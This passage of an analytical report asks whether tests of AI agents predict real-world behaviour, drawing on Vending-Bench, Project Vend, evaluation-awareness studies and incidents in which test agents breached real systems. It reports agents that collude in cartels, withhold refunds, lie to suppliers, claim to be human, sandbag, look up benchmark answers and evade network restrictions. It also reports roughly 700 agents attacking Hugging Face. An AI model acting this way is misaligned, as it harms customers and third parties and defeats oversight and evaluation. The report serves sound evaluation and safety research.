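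The patch study comes closest to testing whether a score predicts performance at work, because METR has both an automatic score and an acceptance rate for each of five models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed the automatic tests on almost the same number of reviewed patches (61 and 60), but GPT-5's code was of substantially lower quality. Acceptance rates also rose more slowly than automatic scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). Five models are too few to show how well automatic scores predict acceptance, and because both measures come from the same patches, the study doesn't test whether the scores predict performance on later work.

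The GitHub study hints that better models bring larger gains, but He and colleagues had difficulty separating the effect of new models from that of growing use. Among early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the effect on commits fell and then levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were its leading models, then rose sharply after the release of Opus 4.5. However, when the researchers tested an invented model release in August 2025, they found an effect as large as those of the real releases.

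Comparing tools is no easier. Between 21 and 30 weeks after adoption, the number of commits that developers wrote themselves or alongside an agent had risen by 199% for users of Claude Code, 94% for users of OpenAI's Codex and 43% for users of GitHub's own agent. But Claude Code may have attracted more skilled programmers, as Demirer and colleagues point out, so the order could reflect differences between the users as much as between the tools.

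### The missing study

A convincing study would score many agents before they start work and then follow them in the same jobs. Patel (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, proposes something similar, which is to judge agents' setups by how well their ranking on a test matches their ranking on tasks outside it. He cites competitions in which rankings changed between public and hidden tasks, and sets out a pilot study with its design registered in advance. A hidden task is still a test, however, so the study described here would use real work. Several shops could run it together:

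1. They choose the agents, including each one's model, instructions and tools, and keep these fixed throughout the study.
2. They score every agent on the job test and publish a forecast before any real work begins.
3. They assign incoming refunds to agents at random, so that no agent gets the easy customers, and hide each agent's identity from the staff who assess it.
4. They measure results that they agreed on beforehand, such as the share of correct refunds, repeat complaints within 60 days and the time staff spend on corrections.
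5. They calculate the correlation between test scores and results, and check whether the scores predict better than simpler information such as each model's release date or price.
6. They use the relationship to forecast results for the next generation of agents, then check those forecasts too.

The number of agents matters more than the number of refunds. If ten agents show a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.86, so the test might predict performance very well or not at all. With 40 agents, the interval runs from 0.22 to 0.70. Even these intervals are too narrow if several agents use the same model, because their results are not independent.

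Each agent still needs enough cases to give a reliable result. Suppose the agents' true success rates average 80%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 500 refunds each, chance adds an error of about 1.8 points, so the reliability of the results is 9/(9 + 3.2), or 0.74. Even a perfect test would correlate with these results at only about √0.74, or 0.86. The shops can correct for this the way psychologists correct for unreliable supervisor ratings.

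They would also have to decide what counts as validity. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that structural and predictive tests of validity give conflicting results for economic benchmarks of leading models. Structural tests examine how scores relate to one another, so a benchmark could pass them and still predict performance at work poorly.

The hardest practical problem is persuading shops to use agents that scored badly. Without them, the study has the same gap as a hiring study with no data on rejected applicants. Shops could limit the risk by having staff approve every refund, but if staff caught most mistakes, a bad agent's results would look like a good one's. Researchers would therefore need to record each agent's decisions before staff correct them, as well as the final result for the customer.

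## One business run in simulation and in reality

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has had them run small businesses both in a simulator and in real offices and shops. In both, the agent finds suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and tries to make a profit. The results cover too few agents to establish that performance in the simulator predicts performance in reality, but they show which real failures had already appeared in simulation and which had not.

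### The first simulator

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the original test, in which the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep one vending machine in place. It can send email, search the web and check its stock and balance. It can also write notes, which it may need because it sees only the latest 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history. For physical work, such as filling the machine or collecting cash, it instructs a second agent that stands in for a human helper. Each tool call moves the clock forward by five minutes to five hours.

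The agent buys stock by writing to wholesalers. If it uses a real company's address, the simulator looks up that company online and GPT-4o writes a plausible reply. The goods arrive a few days after the agent orders them.

The simulated customers never speak to the agent, and a formula determines how much they buy. For each product, GPT-4o sets the normal daily sales, a normal price and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten cans of cola normally sell each day at $2, and the elasticity is −1.5. If the agent charges $2.50, which is 25% above normal, sales fall by 37.5%, to about six cans. The program then adjusts for the day, month, weather and range of products, and adds some random variation.

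Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Its score was its final net worth, counted as cash plus unsold stock at cost price. One person who knew nothing about the task in advance also ran the business, for five hours.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
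| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the best average, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs. There was only one human run, so we can't tell how much people's results would vary. The human run also covered only 67 simulated days, while o3-mini's longest run reached 222, so the totals come from different amounts of trading.

Many of the collapses began with a small mistake. The agent assumed that goods had arrived on the morning of their delivery date and told its helper to restock before they were there. In Sonnet's shortest run, it then decided that the business had failed, declared it closed, and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In o3-mini's worst run, it wrote its tool calls as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages, so nothing happened. Full memory doesn't explain these breakdowns well. Across nine models, the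 correlation between the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167.

The scoring also favoured agents that stopped acting early. Simulated time advanced only when an agent used a tool, so an agent that stopped paid no more fees. Gemini 1.5 Flash made no sales in four of its five runs, yet even its worst result, $476, was higher than the average for GPT-4o, which made sales in every run.

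### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year and scores agents only on their final bank balance. The company had already run real vending machines, and it used what it learned to make the simulator harder. Suppliers may overcharge, change their terms or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. The agents also have better tools for notes and reminders.

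GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515 over five runs and a spread of ±$1,074. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives six-run averages for three newer models: $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Small differences between models mean little with so few runs. For example, Claude Opus 5 is $245 ahead of Opus 4.7, but their spreads are ±$2,094 and ±$1,181.

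According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times Astra's average. This figure does not come from a person playing the game.

A newer model doesn't always score higher. Petersson (2026), in *Vending-Bench*, a talk with the same title as the paper, reports that Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7. He points out that Anthropic had removed a part of the training meant to develop business skills. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* suggests another possible cause. At its highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it had to compress its memory more than twice as often. From the score alone, a buyer couldn't tell whether the model lacked business skill or was run at an unsuitable setting.

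### Project Vend

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Its customers were real Anthropic employees, who could message the agent on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the agent's dealings with suppliers were partly staged. Its email tool couldn't send real emails, and the Andon Labs staff who restocked the fridge for an hourly fee also played the wholesaler, which the agent didn't know.

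The shop lost money. The agent was good at finding unusual products and refused harmful requests. But it passed up an offer of $100 for a $15 six-pack of soda, told customers for a time to pay into an account it had made up, and sold metal cubes for less than they cost. Employees talked it into giving them discounts and free goods. After one employee questioned the point of a 25% employee discount when 99% of the shop's customers were employees, the agent announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it started again within days.

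On 31 March, the agent claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning, it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to email Anthropic's security team. It then recorded an imaginary meeting in which security explained its behavior as an April Fool's joke, and it went back to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode.

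A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes the business after the company changed its model, tools and organisation. Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 ran the business. The agent could now keep customer records, see what it had paid for each item, use a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Its instructions told it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second agent acted as chief executive and a third designed merchandise. The business opened a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Over time, loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

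Anthropic thinks the required checks were among the most useful changes. The chief executive is a less convincing explanation for the improvement. After it was added, the number of discounts fell by about 80%, but it approved roughly eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, and refunds tripled.

The customers had also changed. Anthropic says employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals, which could reduce discounts even if the agent had not improved. Suppose ten people a day ask for a discount and the agent agrees half the time, giving five discounts. If only two people ask and the agent still agrees half the time, it gives one.

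The agent still needed people to catch its mistakes. It was ready to agree to a fixed price for a large January delivery of onions until an employee pointed out that US law bans onion futures. It also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Anthropic then let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal*, who were new to testing the system, try it in their newsroom. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the agents there ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

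### A store and a café

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports seven real vending machines installed in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. In 2026 the company moved on to a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The agents running them advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired staff.

Claude models ran the store. Petersson showed that its bank balance fell from about $100,000 on 4 March to $66,612 on 22 June, partly because of rent. The store made 512 sales worth $17,194, while running the models cost $15,744, or about $31 per sale. Vending-Bench 2 leaves this cost out of its score. The omission hardly matters for GPT-6 Sol, which costs $104 to run for a simulated year, but in the store the models cost 92% of revenue.

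At the café, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost nearly $6,000 between March and early June, not counting fixed costs. It ordered too much stock, and when a customer claimed to have been given a 99% discount, it told the customer how to get the barista to apply the discount. GPT-5.5 then took over, and results improved a little. But Gemini had dealt with the unusual demand that followed the café's press coverage, so the two models didn't face the same conditions.

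GPT-5.5 was harder to fool but made a different mistake. When asked to justify the café's opening hours, it looked at past sales and concluded that the hours were ideal because nobody bought anything outside them, even though the café had never been open at any other time.

### What the simulator had shown and what it had missed

| Failure or difficulty | First simulator | Real businesses | Vending-Bench 2 |
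|---|---|---|---|
| The agent loses track of its job over time | Shown, often after a mistake about a delivery | Two agents spent a night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" | Better notes and reminders |
| Customers talk the agent into discounts | Missed, because customers couldn't talk | Frequent in phase one, and seen again at the café | Customers can demand refunds |
| The agent claims to be human | Missed | Seen in phase one | No specific addition announced |
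| The agent invents a payment account | Missed | Seen in phase one | No specific addition announced |
| Suppliers cheat, deliver late or close | Not part of the test | Andon Labs cites lessons from its machines | Added |

The simulator's biggest omission was conversation with customers. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Petersson said the real shop did worse mainly because people could interact with the agent. More runs of the simulator's first version would never have revealed the discounts, because its customers could respond to a price only by buying more or less.

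The claim to be human was less predictable. Something a little like it had happened in the simulator when Gemini 2.0 Flash decided that its business had failed and began narrating its own actions as a story. But the paper reports no agent claiming to have a body, and the simulator had no customers who could question such a claim.

### Why this is not a paired comparison

The first simulator and the real shop don't provide a paired comparison, which would run the same agent on the same tasks in both settings. Backlund and Petersson's paper on the simulator tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not Sonnet 3.7, which ran the shop. The shop agent also used different tools, had people to do its physical work, and served customers who often tried to trip it up. A later model, Opus 4.7, worked in both settings. It averaged $10,937 in simulation and was one of the models that ran the San Francisco store.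 But a store with staff and San Francisco rent is a much harder business than a vending machine that costs $2 a day.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to increase its net worth in two of its five simulated runs. The real shop's single loss is therefore within the range that the simulator had produced for a similar model, and it doesn't prove that the simulator was too easy.

If the model, tools, customers' requests and human help had all matched, the difference in profit would have been an estimate of the sim-to-real gap, but one real run would still have left a lot to chance. If a simulator were perfect, the real run would be just like another simulated one. After n simulated runs, the chance that it came out lowest of all would be

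1/(n + 1)

With five simulated runs, that probability is 1/6, or 17%. Andon Labs would need 19 simulated runs to bring it down to 5%. Matching runs in several real shops would give a better estimate of the gap between simulation and reality, and running several models in each shop would show whether the simulator ranks the models correctly. The results so far support the narrower conclusion that real customers exposed faults the first simulator could not.

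### Agents that knew the customers were simulated

Since the agent's score is its bank balance, every refund it withholds raises the score slightly. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment it owed "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". This result may show how the agent would treat any customer, or only how it acts when it believes there is nobody to harm.

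Opus 4.6 had earlier formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena version of the test, where several agents run machines at the same location. Andon Labs thought the model had probably detected that it was in a simulation, according to Radio Royal's *This AI just passed the vending machine test*.

Awareness of the simulation doesn't explain all the misconduct. In one run, Opus 4.6 promised a customer a $3.50 refund and then debated whether to pay it. In the reasoning Petersson quotes, the model doesn't mention a simulation. It writes that "every dollar matters" and that the customer would probably give up. An agent that reasons like this might do the same to a real customer.

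Fable 5 was also inconsistent about which misconduct was acceptable in a simulation. It ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", then considered it later in the same run as a form of "market stabilization". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. In Andon Labs' internal business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, a difference at least that large would still occur about 10% of the time.

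A model can score high without misconduct. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra, the leading model, never lied. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 both lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 once understated the prices it had paid by about 21% when telling a new supplier what its previous distributor had charged. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure available or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

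Andon Labs now copies its real businesses to make simulations more convincing. The agent keeps its real history up to a chosen moment, and everything after that is simulated. Petersson says this greatly reduces signs that the agent is aware of the simulation, especially in the first few turns. When he asked the agent in a copy of the San Francisco store whether it was in a simulation, it replied that it was running a real shop. That one answer is weak evidence of what the agent would assume while making a decision.

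Copying also lets a company repeat a real incident. Gemini, which ran one of Andon Labs' radio stations, had played a song known as a Nazi-era army march at a listener's request. Andon Labs recreated that moment 25 times for each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused every time. A model that refuses 25 times in a row could still agree in up to about 11% of such cases (1 − 0.05^(1/25), at 95% confidence).

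## Checking whether the agent thinks it is in a test

Claude Fable 5 skipped a payment in Vending-Bench, reasoning that the customers were only part of a simulation. Other agents may behave better than usual when they recognise a test. In both cases, an accurate record of what the agent did may still be a poor predictor of how it will treat real customers.

Evaluation awareness is researchers' term for an agent's belief, right or wrong, that it is in a test. It matters most in tests of propensity, which measure what an agent tends to do rather than what it can do. If a refund agent resolves a difficult claim because it suspects a test, it has still shown that it can resolve the claim. But if it refuses an angry customer's invalid claim for the same reason, the shop doesn't know what it will do when it doesn't suspect a test.

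Awareness of being tested can distort tests of ability too. In a test built to catch deliberate underperformance, OpenAI's o3 model learned that a high score would block its release, and it misbehaved in 10.8% of attempts. Recognizing a test can also raise a score. The forum overview *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that on BrowseComp, a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 looked for the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the problems.

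The effect on a forecast depends on two things. Suppose an agent misbehaves at rate a when it suspects a test and at rate b when it doesn't, and that it suspects a test in a share q of simulated cases and a share r of real ones. Then

real rate − test rate = (q − r)(b − a)

Suppose the refund agent pays 2% of invalid claims when it suspects a test and 6% when it doesn't (invented numbers). If it suspects a test in half of the simulated cases and 1% of the real ones, it will pay 4% of invalid claims in simulation and about 6% in real use. The two rates would match if the agent were equally suspicious in both settings, or if suspicion didn't affect its behaviour. An evaluator therefore has to measure how often the agent suspects a test in each setting and how much that suspicion changes its behaviour. The example leaves out degrees of suspicion and any other differences between the simulated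 and real cases.

### Three measures of suspicion

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to read each finished transcript and decide whether it came from a test or from real use. They had another model search GPT-5.2's reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. They also searched for metagaming, OpenAI's term for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. For example, an agent is metagaming if its only reason for obeying an instruction not to use code is that a monitor might see the code.

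They applied these measures to real ChatGPT conversations, to past conversations replayed with a new reply from the model, and to six groups of traditional tests.

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Stated suspicion | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
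| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (programming) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (question answering) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

According to its reasoning, the classifier recognized most of the tests by their format, such as exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". When it mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Replayed conversations start from real users' messages, so they contain few such cues. The model states a suspicion that it is being tested less than half as often in replayed conversations as in real ones, but both rates are tiny, corresponding to roughly 21 replayed and 54 real cases in samples of about 300,000.

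The classifier shows that a transcript contains enough evidence to identify it as a test. It doesn't show that the agent used that evidence while working, because the question put to the classifier itself raises the possibility of a test. Relying on stated suspicion misses an agent that recognises a test but doesn't mention it. The monitor checked only for suspicion of an alignment test, so the zeros in the table don't mean that GPT-5.2 took a mathematics competition for ordinary work.

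Metagaming is broader than believing one is in a test, because an agent can also worry about a monitor during real work. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT replies in one sample. An agent could also correctly identify an alignment test but wrongly conclude that obeying a dangerous instruction would earn a good grade. OpenAI found metagaming alongside both good and bad behaviour, so an evaluator can't infer from a high rate which way the result is biased.

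For the scheming tests, the first two measures give a rough range for q. GPT-5.2 probably suspected a test in at least 27% of samples, and nearly all samples contained evidence that could have led it to. With the refund agent's invented rates of 2% and 6%, that range would make the test understate misbehaviour by about 1 to 4 percentage points.

### Recognition without a trace

A model may say less often that it suspects a test because it recognises fewer tests or because it mentions fewer of those it recognises. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a case where the UK AI Security Institute had figures for both recognition and unprompted mentions. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned unprompted that it might be in an evaluation in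 only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

Similar changes in other models are hard to interpret without the second figure, because the rate of stated awareness alone does not show how often a model recognised a test. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found stated awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% from an earlier version of GPT-5.5. Anthropic reports a significant rise for Claude Sonnet 5 over its predecessors.

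OpenAI had the same problem in a test that tempts an agent to falsify regulatory logs. Between a late stage of o3's training and its release, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to hide its reasoning about graders.

One possible way to check is to examine the model's internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models with a probe, a simple formula that estimates a property from that activity. They built it by contrasting prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In every model, the probe separated test questions from real users' messages better than chance. But the correlation between its estimate and the suspicion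 the model stated on the same prompt never exceeded 0.19. The probe may have detected recognition that the models did not state, or some other difference between test questions and ordinary messages.

To find out whether such methods work, a researcher needs to know when a model has silently recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues built a model for this purpose:

1. They wrote about 164,000 fictional documents describing a family of models that add a particular symbol to their answers whenever they believe they are in an evaluation.
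2. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on these documents, so that it adopted the habit.
3. They trained it further to leave both evaluations and the symbol out of its reasoning.
4. They tried to predict from its internal activity, before the symbol appeared, which answers would contain it.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers, but the reasoning mentioned a test question in only 17%. The model had therefore learned to signal that it recognized a test without saying so. Ten probes and two newer types of methods failed to predict the symbol reliably.

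However, the symbol is an imperfect label. In a set of workplace misconduct scenarios, the original Qwen model said it suspected a test in 13.5% of cases, but the trained model produced the symbol in only 0.2%. That rose to just 0.4% when its instructions said it was being evaluated. The experiment is good evidence about exam questions but much weaker evidence about agents at work. For now, an evaluator can't rely on a probe to confirm that an agent believed its environment was real.

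### Changing what the agent believes

Noticing a test may not change how an agent behaves. Comparing runs in which the agent states a suspicion with runs in which it doesn't is an unreliable way to check, because the two groups may contain different tasks. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, found that the open model QwQ carried out harmful requests in 38.8% of the examples without signs of awareness and 16.4% of those with them. They think the rates differed because the requests in the first group were less harmful. To isolate the effect of the agent's belief that it is in a test, researchers have to change that belief while keeping the task the same.

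The simplest way to check whether test awareness changes a model's behaviour is to tell the model it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers in a betting task involving donations, then repeated the task with a note saying the prompt was part of an evaluation of their behaviour. The note greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models and made them mention evaluation more often. But such a note also acts as a warning to be careful, so an agent's own suspicion that it is being tested may have a smaller effect.

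Abdelnabi and Salem edited three open models. They located internal activity that accompanied reasoning about tests and changed the models' parameters to strengthen or weaken it. On one set of harmful requests, QwQ stated that it was aware of being tested 17.7% of the time before editing, and the edits could raise this to 57.9% or reduce it to 0.8%. On two sets of requests, they saw no significant change in how often the models complied. On tasks that involved tools, the effect depended on the model and the task. When harmful tasks had realistic details, making Qwen3 less aware of being tested doubled how often it carried them out, while some other models carried out more of them when they were more aware. When the details were obviously invented, greater awareness made models carry out harmful tasks more often.

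Anthropic also tried to suppress Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the company as reporting "modest increases" in some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, and limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than its tests indicate. Alternatively, suspicion may be part of how it recognises a malicious request, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real criminal and the tests would predict its behaviour fairly well. thezvi adds that the method reduced stated awareness more than unstated awareness, so the experiment may understate the effect.

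*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's later tests, describes the same pattern in Claude Mythos Preview. Suppressing awareness increased cooperation with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Even with awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression. Internal measurements found awareness in about 29% of the test scenarios, and the summary treats the other 71% as a more reliable guide to the model's behaviour. This is reasonable only if the measurements catch most cases where the model recognises a test without saying so, and Donnelly and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that they do.

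A belief about what the grader rewards can matter as much as a belief about being in a test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained two copies of the same model on fictional documents with opposite messages. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain feature f and that another authority, such as the developer, prefers its opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

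grader gap = (rate of f when the grader rewards f) − (rate of f when the grader rewards the opposite)

If f is completing the task at any cost, and the first copy does so in 70% of cases and the second in 20% (invented numbers), the gap is 50 points. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the developer would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues first used neutral features of programming style, and the gap tended to grow over the course of o3's training. They then tested honesty, including with a task in which an agent promises its supervisor not to use a tool that it needs to finish the job. How often a late version of the model kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, while an early version changed little. The result shows that an agent can pass an honesty test because it has guessed what the test rewards.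 It doesn't show how the released o3 behaves, because these versions had received no safety training.

Donnelly and colleagues also cite work that found at most small effects when researchers inserted or removed statements of awareness in open models' reasoning. Across these studies, the effect ranges from nothing to a doubling and can go in either direction. They therefore don't support a standard correction, and a shop would have to measure the effect on its own agent and tasks.

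### What more realistic tests achieved

An evaluator can also try to prevent suspicion, as the UK AI Security Institute did when testing whether a model would sabotage AI safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) started from Petri, a program in which one language model creates a scenario for another and simulates its users and tools. They added the system prompt and tools of a close copy of the coding agent Claude Code.

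On ordinary programming tasks, models that had to pick the simulated transcript from a pair did little better than guessing, and the best was right 62% of the time. They could still identify the test in the sabotage scenarios, because the task itself was unusual even though the software was realistic. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly found that open models' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was.

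Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason before answering, and an early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%, which makes the lack of sabotage harder to interpret. The researchers point out that a task that makes the agent suspicious distorts a forecast less if the same task also occurs in real use, because the agent would be suspicious there too. In the formula above, q and r would both be high.

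Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, improved Petri by revising each step of the scenario before the agent saw it. The simulator drafts a message or tool reply, and a copy of the model under test explains how to make it look more like real use. The simulator then revises the draft, and another copy of the model chooses the more convincing version. In the main experiment, four drafts each went through two rounds of revision, and the winning versions were then compared to choose the one to use.

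The model under test compared each finished simulated transcript with one from real use and chose the more realistic one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the simulated one 50% of the time.

| Model | Wins for ordinary Petri | Wins after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

Even with these gains, the simulations remain far from 50%, especially for the two models hardest to fool. The same model criticised the drafts, chose among them and judged the result, so some of the gain may reflect what that model rates as realistic. In programming tasks, placing the agent inside real coding software raised Sonnet 4.6's figure from 9% to 21%, but no other model exceeded 3% with this method.

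Revising the scenarios also changed the average misbehaviour scores, which rose for three of the models and fell for GPT-5.5. The revision changed the content of the scenarios as well as their realism, so the rises don't necessarily show that suspicion had been hiding misconduct. In ordinary Petri scenarios, harmful requests tend to be blunt, and Sonnet 4.6 refuses them. In the revised versions, the harm was a small part of routine work, and Sonnet often went along with it even after identifying the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5 had scored badly mainly because it took drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it found wrongdoing and had nobody to turn to. The revised scenarios no longer put it in that position.

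Making a scenario more realistic can therefore stop it from testing what it was meant to test. All four models' scenarios drifted from their original instructions, and GPT-5.5's drifted most. Only about 9% of its criticisms took account of the test's aim, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. An evaluator testing whether an agent reports fraud, for example, has to check that the revised scenario still contains fraud.

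### Tests that reached real systems

An evaluator can make the opposite mistake of believing that a test is sealed when it isn't. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, as it explained in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to have no contact with one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

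METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. If so, they knew they were being scored, but this did not protect the company they attacked.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured and that malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

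Investigators can't infer that OpenAI's agents took Hugging Face for part of the exercise from their interest in the scorer, or what Anthropic's models believed about their targets from the test being misconfigured. If an agent attacks a real company because its instructions describe a practice target, it has followed the instructions in the wrong place and the evaluator needs to repair the test, but if it knows the company is real and attacks it anyway, it has shown a dangerous propensity. To tell these cases apart, investigators need the agent's reasoning from before the attack, though even that may omit what the agent had recognised.

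Abdelnabi and Salem's models complied with harmful requests more readily when the details looked invented and the models were highly aware of being tested. This suggests that an agent that is sure nothing around it is real may do things it would otherwise refuse, and those actions cause real harm if the simulation has not stayed sealed off from real systems.

### A check on belief and a check on containment

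A shop that tests its refund agent for leniency should find out whether suspicion affects the result. It can do so with the same cases it already uses:

1. Measure suspicion in both the test and a sample of real conversations, because the forecast depends on the difference.
2. Define in advance what counts as a statement of suspicion. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents in a simulated workplace, counts reasoning that calls the situation a test, mentions a grader outside the story or treats the people as invented. The word "evaluate" isn't enough.
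3. Question a copy of the agent after the run, so that the question can't influence the work.
4. Run each case in two versions that differ only in a cue, such as a customer's address at "example.com" or at an ordinary email provider, and compare the decisions.
5. Count every attempt. Petri can go back and try again when an agent mentions a test, and an evaluator who scores only the last attempt may be selecting for silence.

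The paired cases in step 4 estimate b − a, provided that the cue changes how often the agent suspects a test. If the agent pays 2% of invalid claims in one version and 6% in the other, the shop needs about 400 independent cases of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The check becomes impractical when misconduct is rare, because the shop would need about 120,000 cases of each version to have the same chance of distinguishing one wrong payment in 5,000 cases from two.

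Containment needs a separate check that doesn't depend on what the agent believes or how well it usually behaves. Before the first run, an engineer using the agent's permissions should confirm that nothing in the test can reach a real customer, bank or website. The shop should use invented passwords and account numbers, record outgoing connections somewhere the agent can't alter, and stop the run automatically if it detects one. It should repeat the check whenever anyone changes the setup, especially if the change is meant to make the test more realistic.

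A test environment still needs to be sealed even if the agent rarely tries to get around its restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that, during the company's own use, the model occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately, in order to finish the user's task. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, but at a rate of 0.01%, a million completions would still include 100 attempts.

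## Replaying real conversations to forecast behaviour after release

Evaluators who can't simulate customers convincingly can use real conversations instead. In deployment simulation, a developer has a new model reply to past conversations and uses the rate of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. Williams and colleagues tested the method on ChatGPT and compared its forecasts with the real rates, a check that few simulated tests allow.

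### The five steps

Suppose the refund shop wants to replace the model behind its agent. It would proceed as follows:

1. Sample past conversations. The shop picks customers' messages at random from recent chats with the old agent. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes the rest.
2. Regenerate the next reply. The new agent answers the chosen message in a setting as close as possible to the live service.
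3. Look for new faults. An automated audit searches the replies for misbehaviour that isn't yet on the shop's list.
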